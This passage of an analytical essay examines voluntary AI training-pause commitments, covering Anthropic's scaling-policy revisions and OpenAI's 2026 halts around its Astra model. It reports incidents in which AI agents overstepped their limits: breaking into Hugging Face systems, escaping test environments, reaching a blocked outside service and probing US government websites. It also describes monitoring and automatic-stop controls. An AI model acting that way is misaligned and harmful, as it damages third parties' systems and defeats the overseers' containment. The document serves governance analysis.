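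The same pressure would apply to an AI developer ordered to withdraw a model that hospitals or banks use every day. It would be weaker if customers could go back to an older model or switch to a competitor's. Pausing the training of a new model takes nothing away from existing customers, so a regulator could order a pause without causing a shortage like the one in 2022. The developer would still lose future sales, and its investors might object.

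## Anthropic's promise to pause and its removal in February 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once promised to pause training of more capable models if its safety work fell behind. Customers would keep the models they already had. But Anthropic wrote the promise itself, so unlike Abbott, it could change the terms without asking a judge or a regulator. It removed the promise in February 2026 and had never announced that the conditions for a pause had been met.

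### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The first edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2 because the model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was not yet much use to an attacker. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic's examples of a catastrophe were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

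At each level, Anthropic had to protect a model's weights against theft before training it and protect the model against misuse before releasing it. The company therefore wrote that it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it became able to build more capable models sooner than it could put the required safeguards in place. "Scaling" meant making models more capable, whether with more computing power or better algorithms. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the British government, called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

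Anthropic planned to stop before a model became dangerous. It would test a model every time its effective compute grew fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements made after training. Effective compute measures the computing power used to make a model, and counts better algorithms as extra computing power. The tests were meant to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the model would become dangerous. If that point were 600 units, the warning would be set at 100. A model tested at 99 units would not trigger it, but Anthropic would test again at 396 units, before the model reached 600.

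If a test indicated that a model was close to the next level before that level's security measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. It could resume if it decided the test had been too sensitive, but only after writing a better test and amending the policy. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had put those measures in place. If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

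Anthropic also anticipated commercial pressure. It promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause", and said in a footnote that it would not use other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own. It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would consult governments before loosening its rules and explain itself publicly as far as possible.

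The 2023 policy specified what would trigger a pause, which activity would stop and when it could resume. In those respects it was much more complete than the Seoul text. But every decision stayed inside the company. Anthropic's staff designed the tests, ran them and judged whether a result was a false alarm. The board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as external, but the policy gave the trust no veto over amendments. Nobody could collect a penalty if Anthropic failed to pause.

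### Changes in 2024 and 2025

The second edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), took effect on 15 October 2024. Anthropic kept its commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but changed how it would recognise a dangerous model. It dropped the fixed tests and the sixfold buffer, and doubled the longest interval between full assessments to six months. Staff now had to make a case that a model was still far enough below each threshold. This put the burden of proof on those claiming a model was safe, but left more to judgement, because the company no longer named in advance the test results that would make it stop. If a model showed an early ability to replicate itself, Anthropic would no longer automatically apply stricter safeguards, but would do more testing and speed up its preparations.

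On the same day, Anthropic disclosed four ways it had fallen short of the policy's first edition. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late. It had replaced some of the specified autonomy tasks without amending the policy, though the change arguably required an amendment. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In one subject, the tests had not been designed to provide the sixfold buffer.

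Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, and none looks like an attempt to avoid a pause. But for three of the four, its remedy included loosening or clarifying the rule, an option not open to an irrigator who had pumped for three days too long. Anthropic concluded that it needed to track its own compliance better and that it also needed "more flexibility".

In March 2025 Anthropic withdrew a second promise from the first edition, to define the tests for ASL-4 before developing any ASL-3 model. It said thresholds did not fall neatly into levels, and promised instead to reconsider all of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It described two abilities that would call for ASL-4 protection: substantially helping a state weapons programme and dramatically speeding up AI progress. It left the safeguards mostly undefined.

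Shortly before Anthropic first had to meet the ASL-3 standard, it also narrowed the range of thieves against whom it had to protect its model weights. The previous edition of its policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), effective 14 May 2025, excluded all state-compromised insiders and any sophisticated insider, which it defined as someone with standing access to the systems that process the weights, or the right to request temporary access. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards that month, at most 17 days after the new version took effect.

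Anthropic called the revision minor. It argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, and that this was more likely to result from a trick for bypassing the safeguards than from theft by an employee. That argument about risk is reasonable, but Anthropic also wrote in the same edition that if a new model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, "we will pause training until we have implemented" the standard. Narrowing the standard therefore made a pause easier to avoid.

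Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic full-time that January to work on the policy, later said that some colleagues had thought the company was trying to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights. He considered this unrealistic in the time available, though he thought Anthropic probably met a lower standard that did not cover such employees. The old wording would not necessarily have forced a pause, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve temporary measures that gave equal protection. Still, Anthropic would probably have struggled to meet the original requirement, and relaxed it days before it applied.

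### What version 3.0 removed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its whole policy with version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The new version has one column for what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and another for what it thinks every leading developer should do. Anthropic hopes to promote the measures in the second column by example and by lobbying, but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

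Anthropic's recommendations for all developers differ most from its own plans in the case of a model that could automate AI research. It recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that nobody could steal it or use it to cause a catastrophe, including hackers backed by a leading state and the developer's own staff, up to the chief executive. For itself, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development and thorough tests of the model's behaviour. It could do all of this and keep training without meeting the standard it recommends.

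Two publications replaced the old duty to pause. Anthropic sets public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its progress, but calls these goals "not hard commitments". It must also explain, in Risk Reports due every three to six months, whether the benefits of its models justify their dangers. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and decide whether to go ahead.

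One procedural check became stronger. If Anthropic wants to proceed largely because rivals' models make its own contribution to the danger relatively small, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report, and the company must describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. This gives the trust something close to a veto when commercial pressure is likely to be strongest, although the trust is not obliged to refuse approval.

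### The delays Anthropic still promises

Some conditional halts remain in Appendix A, where Anthropic sets out three commitments that depend on its competitors. The appendix defines a "highly capable" model as one that crosses the threshold for automating research.

| Scenario | What Anthropic must find | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Yes, until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
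| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence shows that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk | Yes, until its own protection is at least as good |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence shows that one competitor has a clearly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Not necessarily, but it must make a significant effort to catch up |

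In all three cases Anthropic has to judge its competitors, and it admits that it will often lack the information because developers keep their unreleased models and much of their security work secret. If the evidence is unclear, neither of the first two duties applies, which makes it easier for Anthropic to carry on. In the hypothetical Tarn Labs promise, outside biologists only had to score Tarn's own model.

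The two scenarios in which Anthropic must delay also leave out the most likely kind of race. Suppose Anthropic builds a highly capable model while a competitor with weak safeguards is three months behind. Anthropic would have no duty to delay, because it is not far enough ahead for the first scenario, and the competitor's weak safeguards rule out the second, even if every other company is careful.

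When the first scenario applies, Anthropic must delay because it has a lead, but delaying shrinks that lead. If Anthropic were eight months ahead and stopped for eight months while others kept working, its lead would be gone and the duty to delay would have ended by then, whether or not Anthropic had made its model safe. This follows from the company's reasoning about careless rivals, but it limits any compulsory pause to roughly the length of the lead. Karnofsky described the appendix as a signal of intentions and did not claim that it solved coordination between companies.

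### A research threshold that kept changing

Anthropic had revised version 3.0 four times by July 2026. Two of the revisions changed the automated-research threshold, which triggers both mandatory delays.

The idea behind the threshold dates from October 2024, when Anthropic first added a threshold for AI research to its policy. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the effective compute of the leading models had grown about 35-fold a year. This combined 4.2-fold growth in computing power, 2.8-fold gains from better algorithms and threefold gains from improvements after training. Two years of such progress in one would mean

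35² = 1,225

which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000-fold. In version 3.0 it put the test in words, asking whether a model could fit two years' worth of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling the speed of progress or merely doubling the productivity of researchers, who might then run short of computing power. Version 3.1, from 2 April, settled on the speed of progress.

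Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, sets two conditions, either of which crosses the threshold. The first is that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The second is that overall AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, so that further acceleration seems likely. Progress must be twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would otherwise expect and the best sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much to research.

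This second test can miss a large effect. Suppose models normally improve ninefold a year, so doubling the speed of progress would mean an 81-fold yearly gain. Chips then become scarce, and without AI systems doing research the yearly gain would fall to threefold. If AI brings it back up to ninefold, it has doubled the speed of progress compared with what would have happened without it. But Anthropic says it would not count the threshold as crossed, because it wants to detect runaway self-improvement, and there is less reason to expect that when the total yearly gain is unchanged.

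The reasoning is defensible, and Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But the company also supplies the estimate of what would have happened without AI. Anyone could use a public gauge to check the Shasta's flow against the 50 cfs threshold, whereas an outsider could hardly check whether Anthropic's trigger had occurred, even if the definition had stayed the same.

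The other changes were mixed. In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in circumstances the appendix does not cover, and in the current text it "would strongly consider" doing so. This gives some indication of its intentions, but any company is free to pause. Version 3.2 let the trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 also cut the guaranteed audience for fully unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, so fewer people inside the company may be able to spot an omission.

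### Anthropic's case against its old promise

Anthropic mainly argued that one company's pause would not remove the danger, which depends on all developers together. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic would also fall behind the leading developers and lose much of its ability to study the most advanced models and influence policy. It acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

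The argument has force if a pause by Anthropic would change little except which company leads, but less if it would persuade governments or other developers to act. Karnofsky doubted that it would. He expected a lone pause to make Anthropic look alarmist, and thought some competitors would treat it as an opportunity. He also argued that a company in the lead is better placed to propose that everyone slow down. He did not rule out a future lone pause, but did not want the company bound to one in advance.

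The 2025 edition already partly addressed the problem. One of its footnotes allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to admit how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and press the US government to act. This reversed the spirit of the 2023 footnote on other companies' models, but the exception applied only when a careless rival was at or near the threshold. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can cross the threshold first, unless it is clearly ahead or all its relevant competitors are demonstrably careful. Fear of careless rivals therefore explains adding an escape clause better than it explains removing the general promise.

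Anthropic gave other reasons in its announcement. It had expected the thresholds to produce clear warnings that would persuade governments and other companies. Instead, its models entered what it called a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are already available. The US government had also moved towards promoting AI growth and competitiveness.

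Anthropic might also have been unable to build the next safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Karnofsky said the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the higher thresholds within about two years. He saw no plausible way to prepare in that time except by pausing, possibly for years, or by restricting the company's models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that were easy to meet and then claimed to meet them, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

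The old rules also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that such a declaration would have brought very costly safeguards or even a pause. Karnofsky, writing from inside the company, said that staff preparing a Risk Report under those rules would constantly have had to argue either that a model was below the threshold or that the safeguards were good enough, because any other conclusion would have had dire consequences for Anthropic. He thought people could describe the danger more honestly if an unwelcome finding did not oblige them to stop.

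He is probably right about the pressure, and his account is unusually direct evidence that a company's stake in the result can distort its judgement of whether a trigger has been met. Another remedy, besides removing the consequence, is to give that judgement to someone without the stake, as Abbott's decree does by letting the FDA order a halt. Anthropic accepts this in principle, writing that outside bodies should ideally decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. Under version 3.0, however, outside reviewers can publish their disagreement but cannot stop a model.

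### The dispute over whether Anthropic broke its word

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on, and he collected statements from several of those people. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company the way Ulysses was bound to the mast as he passed the Sirens. Some had said the company was ready to pause if it could not protect its model weights from state-backed hackers. Ruben Bloom said employees had first reassured him that Anthropic would not push AI capabilities forward, and that once that idea was gone, the safety policy became the reassurance.

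In 2023 a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the pause sentence and accused the critic of not having read it. After version 3.0 appeared, Hubinger said he had only meant that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. His literal words fit that explanation, but a reader in 2023 could easily have inferred that the lines would stay in place.

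Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also studies AI risk, said Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety and to argue for voluntary rules when governments might have considered stricter ones. If so, Anthropic benefited from the promise before having to give anything up to keep it, as Tarn did in the example of time inconsistency.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded a good deal of this. He wrote that much of the 2023 text, and many statements by staff, had presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than version 3.0 reflects. He called this poor judgement, included himself in the criticism, and agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment. But he disputed that it had made regulation less likely, arguing that the idea had been to test such commitments in companies before governments wrote them into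 law. He also said that staff had widely been able to see early discussion of something like version 3.0 since January 2025. The published policy kept its pause clause until February 2026.

Anthropic's defenders can also cite the policy's text. The board could amend the policy from the start, and Anthropic called the commitments "our current best guess" in its 2023 announcement. Karnofsky said that a voluntary pause had never been a main goal of such policies and that he had always favoured escape clauses, which his 2024 Carnegie paper supports. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone" and denied that the company had made a U-turn.

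Anthropic seems to have followed its own procedure, since the board approved the new version. But in 2023 it had written that it expected most updates to be "incremental", such as adding a level or adjusting the tests. Removing the general duty to pause went far beyond that. The company acted within its formal rights, but it also broke a promise in the ordinary sense of the word, because it encouraged people to rely on the commitment and then withdrew it as it became clear what keeping it would require.

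Many of the critics did not want Anthropic to pause just because it had promised to. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and said Anthropic was right to abandon it, but should still be held accountable for having made the promise. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change openly and in advance, which he thought was more honest than quietly breaking the policy later. He also promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at real cost.

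Chris Painter of METR, also quoted in TIME, liked the emphasis on public risk reports but feared that without a fixed threshold, the danger could rise gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm.

### Whether Anthropic ever ignored a trigger

Anthropic did act on one threshold in May 2025, when it could no longer make a good enough case that its models were below the level for ASL-3. It activated the stricter safeguards without waiting for proof of danger. The need to comply with the policy had pushed staff to develop better filters against weapons advice, which helped make this possible. The company later described the costs of these safeguards as reasonable. This shows that a voluntary commitment can make a developer spend money and effort on safety, but not that the developer would stop training.

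The closest call after that came on 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0. Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the first threshold for automated research, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and that its assessments were more subjective than it would have liked. The 2025 edition required the company to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that this was unlikely, and an outside judge might have decided that Anthropic had not shown this.

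Even so, the opposite verdict would probably not have caused a pause. For a model past that threshold, the 2025 edition required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic said it already had, and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 the same day, but did not concede that the policy required one. The higher thresholds, for helping state weapons programmes and for dramatically speeding up AI progress, were the ones that might have stopped training. Anthropic never declared that a model had crossed either of them, and said it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

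On the public evidence, Anthropic withdrew its promise before it could bind, rather than meeting a trigger for a pause and ignoring it. The episode is therefore a poor test of whether the company would have stopped once it met a trigger, but a good test of whether a promise it had the right to amend would survive the prospect of a very expensive halt. In the p × F + L test, the penalty F was zero. Anthropic lost some trust, which is part of L, by changing the policy early, while keeping the promise might have meant a pause lasting years.

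Anthropic would have found it much harder to remove its promise to pause if it had been under a consent decree. It could have argued that the political climate had changed unexpectedly, or that the security it needed had proved impossible to achieve alone. Competition would have been a weaker argument under the *Rufo* rule on anticipated events, because in 2023 the company had promised to budget for a pause and refused to treat other developers' dangerous models as a reason to build its own.

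## OpenAI's training pauses of August and September 2026

Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause before it had declared that any model met the conditions. OpenAI still had a similar promise in August 2026, when its next model, Astra, came close to a level of hacking ability at which development was supposed to stop. OpenAI paused some work that month and more in September. The main pauses lasted days or weeks, and the company alone decided when each began and ended.

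### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI first published its safety framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. In 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to deal with legal duties such as those under the EU's AI Act, but kept the older policy in use.

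Each kind of ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, so OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model that reaches Critical could open new routes, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans a release. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

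In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

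That release condition is loose because, read literally, it lets OpenAI end the halt by specifying the safeguards, although other passages require safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. The framework has several pages of example safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level.

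An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can act without consulting them. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI may ask outsiders to test a model, but they cannot order a halt, and the company owes nothing if it continues.

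The framework also has a competitor clause, which says that if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of ability. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than Google's, which don't require Google to announce that it is taking a competitor's release into account. But OpenAI's advisory group also considers rivals' models when it makes its ordinary judgement of whether safeguards are good enough, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce that. OpenAI did not invoke the competitor clause in its posts about Astra.

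### The halts of August

In July, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In response, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way of running code, then reviewed the other jobs one at a time.

Astra was not involved in the attack. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI posted on 7 August, the company had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capability in the model. OpenAI paused Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue.

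On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed two more halts, both in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. The company reported the outcome of the largest halt two weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026).

| What stopped | What continued | What ended the halt |
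|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Sales of existing models | Two weeks of work on security and monitoring |
| Astra work below the new security standard | Astra work that met the standard | Each job could resume once it met the standard |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests | OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place |

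OpenAI did not announce a halt to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, when the model learns from a large body of data. On 1 September, the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

OpenAI presented every halt as its own decision and did not name the people who made it. It is also unclear who was measuring the danger. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded in July its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). If the newspaper was right, OpenAI broke up the team just before a model first approached the threshold.

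### Whether OpenAI followed its framework

Whether OpenAI met its duty to halt depends on when the trigger occurred, which is unclear. On 7 August the company said only that it could not rule out Critical ability. On 1 September it announced that Astra was definitely Critical, in the same post that declared the safeguards good enough for release. If that formal finding was the trigger, OpenAI could regard the release condition as already met.

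If the trigger is instead counted from 7 August, the framework seems to have required a halt to all Astra development until OpenAI specified a Critical standard, yet some Astra work continued. OpenAI could reply that the stricter controls it announced that day were the standard, so work that met them could continue. It could also cite a passage that calls for extra safeguards during development when a model is only forecast to reach Critical. Constantin (2026) accepted in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that the steps followed the framework's rules.

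OpenAI's reading is defensible, but it makes the halt very easy to end. If a company can write the standard after the trigger occurs, it can choose one that much of its work already meets or soon will. Abbott's decree, by contrast, set out in advance what the company had to do before it could ask the FDA for permission to restart.

OpenAI missed its expectation that it would update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August it was still rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later it classified Astra under the old text. An expectation is weaker than a promise, but this one was sensible, because missing it meant that OpenAI decided what a Critical model required while it had one waiting for release.

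### Astra's release

By 1 September, in tests led by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. It became the first model OpenAI classified as Critical.

One of OpenAI's two main grounds for releasing Astra anyway was that it was harder to misuse. In tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It still complied with about one request in twelve, so OpenAI also relied on separate filters and tighter limits for suspicious accounts.

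The other was that Astra seemed less likely to attack anything on its own initiative. OpenAI built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, that tempted a model to attack the systems around it instead of solving its assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of cases, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but a test based on one known incident gives weaker evidence about kinds of incident nobody has thought of yet.

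The company has said less about why it restarted the large training run. On 18 August it was waiting for smaller runs to provide "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the model would behave as its developers intended. Ten days later it restarted the run, saying the new requirements were in place, but it published no results from the smaller runs. The test scores it did publish were for Astra, whereas the larger runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra. OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical four days after the restart.

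OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra in early September. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September, demand was so heavy that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers the most advanced hacking functions at first, then widen access for people defending computer systems.

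### The September halt

The monitoring system that OpenAI described in August included a small conditional halt. If the system flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it would alert the safety, security and research teams. If they could not establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the activity.

On 20 September an AI agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot service that OpenAI had meant to block. *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026), a report for Chinese state television, gives the timing from OpenAI's technical report. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, but they ended the run only after two and a half hours. If this alert was the most serious kind, the 30-minute rule should have stopped the activity much sooner. OpenAI may have given the alert a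 lower priority because it considered the incident less severe than earlier ones.

OpenAI published the technical report on Friday 25 September. The same day, it disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Within hours, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), it announced that it had stopped training and testing its latest models and had stopped running them with tools. This halt was much broader than the one in August, when OpenAI let some Astra training and testing continue.

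OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. On 28 September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any leading reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases, the detailed arguments about risk used in other dangerous industries. But OpenAI called that an aspiration, so it did not have to produce a safety case before resuming. It resumed training on 1 October, less than a week after stopping.

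### Written rule or public embarrassment

The decision of 7 August is the best evidence that the framework affected what OpenAI did. Outsiders could not have known how well Astra had done in internal tests, so OpenAI could have withheld the result, at least for a while. Instead, it announced the finding within a day and described it in the framework's terms. Constantin thought this might be the first time a leading developer had slowed down because of what its own model could do.

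However, OpenAI was already under pressure. According to Constantin, its agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in the preceding three weeks. A company in that position has good reason to be seen acting cautiously, whatever its policy requires. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach, but in September it linked its longest general stoppage, a two-week pause, to that breach. It said the pause came "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" and was meant to strengthen the systems used for training. The framework does not require a halt after an incident.

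The September pause has an even weaker link to the framework. If OpenAI finds evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, the framework requires it to check the evidence and review the safeguards. OpenAI stopped most work on its latest models, which was more than that rule required. It stopped five days after the training incident but only hours after telling the public about the government websites. The investigation may have taken five days, but the timing is also consistent with a reaction to the publicity.

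OpenAI deserves credit for a halt that went beyond what the rules required, but the halt does not help anyone predict what the company will do next time. Condon reported that OpenAI expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged. Without a written trigger, outsiders cannot tell which problems would be serious enough to stop training, or whether the company would stop for one the public had not heard about.

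### What the pauses cost OpenAI

OpenAI has said several times that slowing down hurt the company. In August it wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It later said that pausing the training and testing of its most capable models had hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of a post by chief executive Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company.

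In its posts about Astra, OpenAI gave no figure for lost revenue or market share. The only cost it quantified was monitoring, which it estimated adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. That is substantial, but it is a continuing expense of operating with better safeguards, and OpenAI would have to pay it even if it never paused again.

Going by the public dates, Astra was delayed by roughly five weeks at most. OpenAI released it within five weeks of first announcing the possible Critical finding, and some of that time would have gone on testing and preparation anyway. The company probably lost some revenue by releasing Astra later, but a shortage of computing power was already limiting how many new subscribers it could take, and demand exceeded what it could serve once the model was out. The delay to future models may have mattered more, but outsiders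 cannot estimate it without knowing OpenAI's original schedule.

Competitors could keep training during the pauses. Constantin reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026) that Anthropic saw no need to pause in August. Anthropic did delay some of its training in November. No government required all developers to stop, and President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

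In the p × F + L test, F was zero because OpenAI's framework imposed no penalty for continuing. The other losses, L, were unusually large that summer. Lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down, some OpenAI employees had resigned, and former researchers were issuing public warnings. Altman gave a reason of this kind, saying the shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence that US companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

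A short halt can make sense for a developer even without a penalty. Tarn Labs, the invented developer, would lose $1 million for each day it halted, or $30 million if it ignored the trigger. If a halt of any length would avoid the $30 million loss, Tarn does better to halt than to ignore the trigger as long as the halt lasts less than 30 days. OpenAI's pauses are evidence that a developer will accept a delay of a few weeks when its reputation is at stake. They are little evidence of how a developer would respond to a halt of a year or more, which is what Anthropic feared when it dropped its promise.

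Altman seems to have recognized that pausing alone has limits. In August he wrote that the whole field would have to agree on shared standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). By 11 September he was telling employees about a possible voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies.

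### What outsiders could check

Outsiders could confirm parts of the incidents because they involved other organisations' systems. The Securities and Exchange Commission said that no nonpublic information had been accessed, and the Department of Education found no evidence that its website or databases had been affected. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education site. OpenAI had not confirmed that detail when Condon reported it.

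Nobody could monitor OpenAI's halts the way state officials in the Scott Valley could use an online meter to see when an irrigation district stopped diverting water. When OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August, it used the past tense, which suggests that the pause was already over, but ABC News reported that the company "would pause" some training. If a national broadcaster could not tell from the announcement whether the halt was past or future, the public had little chance of checking whether it was real.

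The pauses were probably real. Many employees would have known if the training runs had continued, and a false claim would have been a serious risk for a company under such scrutiny. But outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's account of what it had stopped, for how long, and whether the safeguards were ready when it restarted. OpenAI did not announce agreements with outside assessors working inside the company until mid-November.

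### The framework of 18 November

In November, OpenAI changed its approach to stopping work. On the 9th it introduced Control Room, which its *Safety* news page describes as "a new way to track and stop AI workloads". On the 18th it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a framework with separate safeguards for research, internal use and release to customers.

Under the new rules, OpenAI trains models in an environment with no internet connection. The monitoring system automatically stops the job if it detects that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, OpenAI must also be able to cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

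The automatic stop has a much clearer trigger than the Critical threshold. A machine can detect contact with the internet, whereas OpenAI needed weeks of tests to judge whether a model could attack "many" well-protected systems. The automatic stop also takes the decision away from people who might hesitate. In the September incident, the run ended more than two hours after the reviewers arrived. An automatic stop would have saved most of that time if it had worked as intended. The 35-second limit would have helped less, because it starts only when someone gives the order.

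OpenAI's automatic stop resembles the rule that makes Abbott stop production when it finds bacteria in its formula, except that Abbott also answers to an outside agency. OpenAI's stop also covers much less. It ends one job and loses the company perhaps a few hours or days of work, so there is little commercial reason to override it. Halting the development of a valuable model for months would cost far more, and detecting internet access does not show whether a model has become too capable to develop safely.

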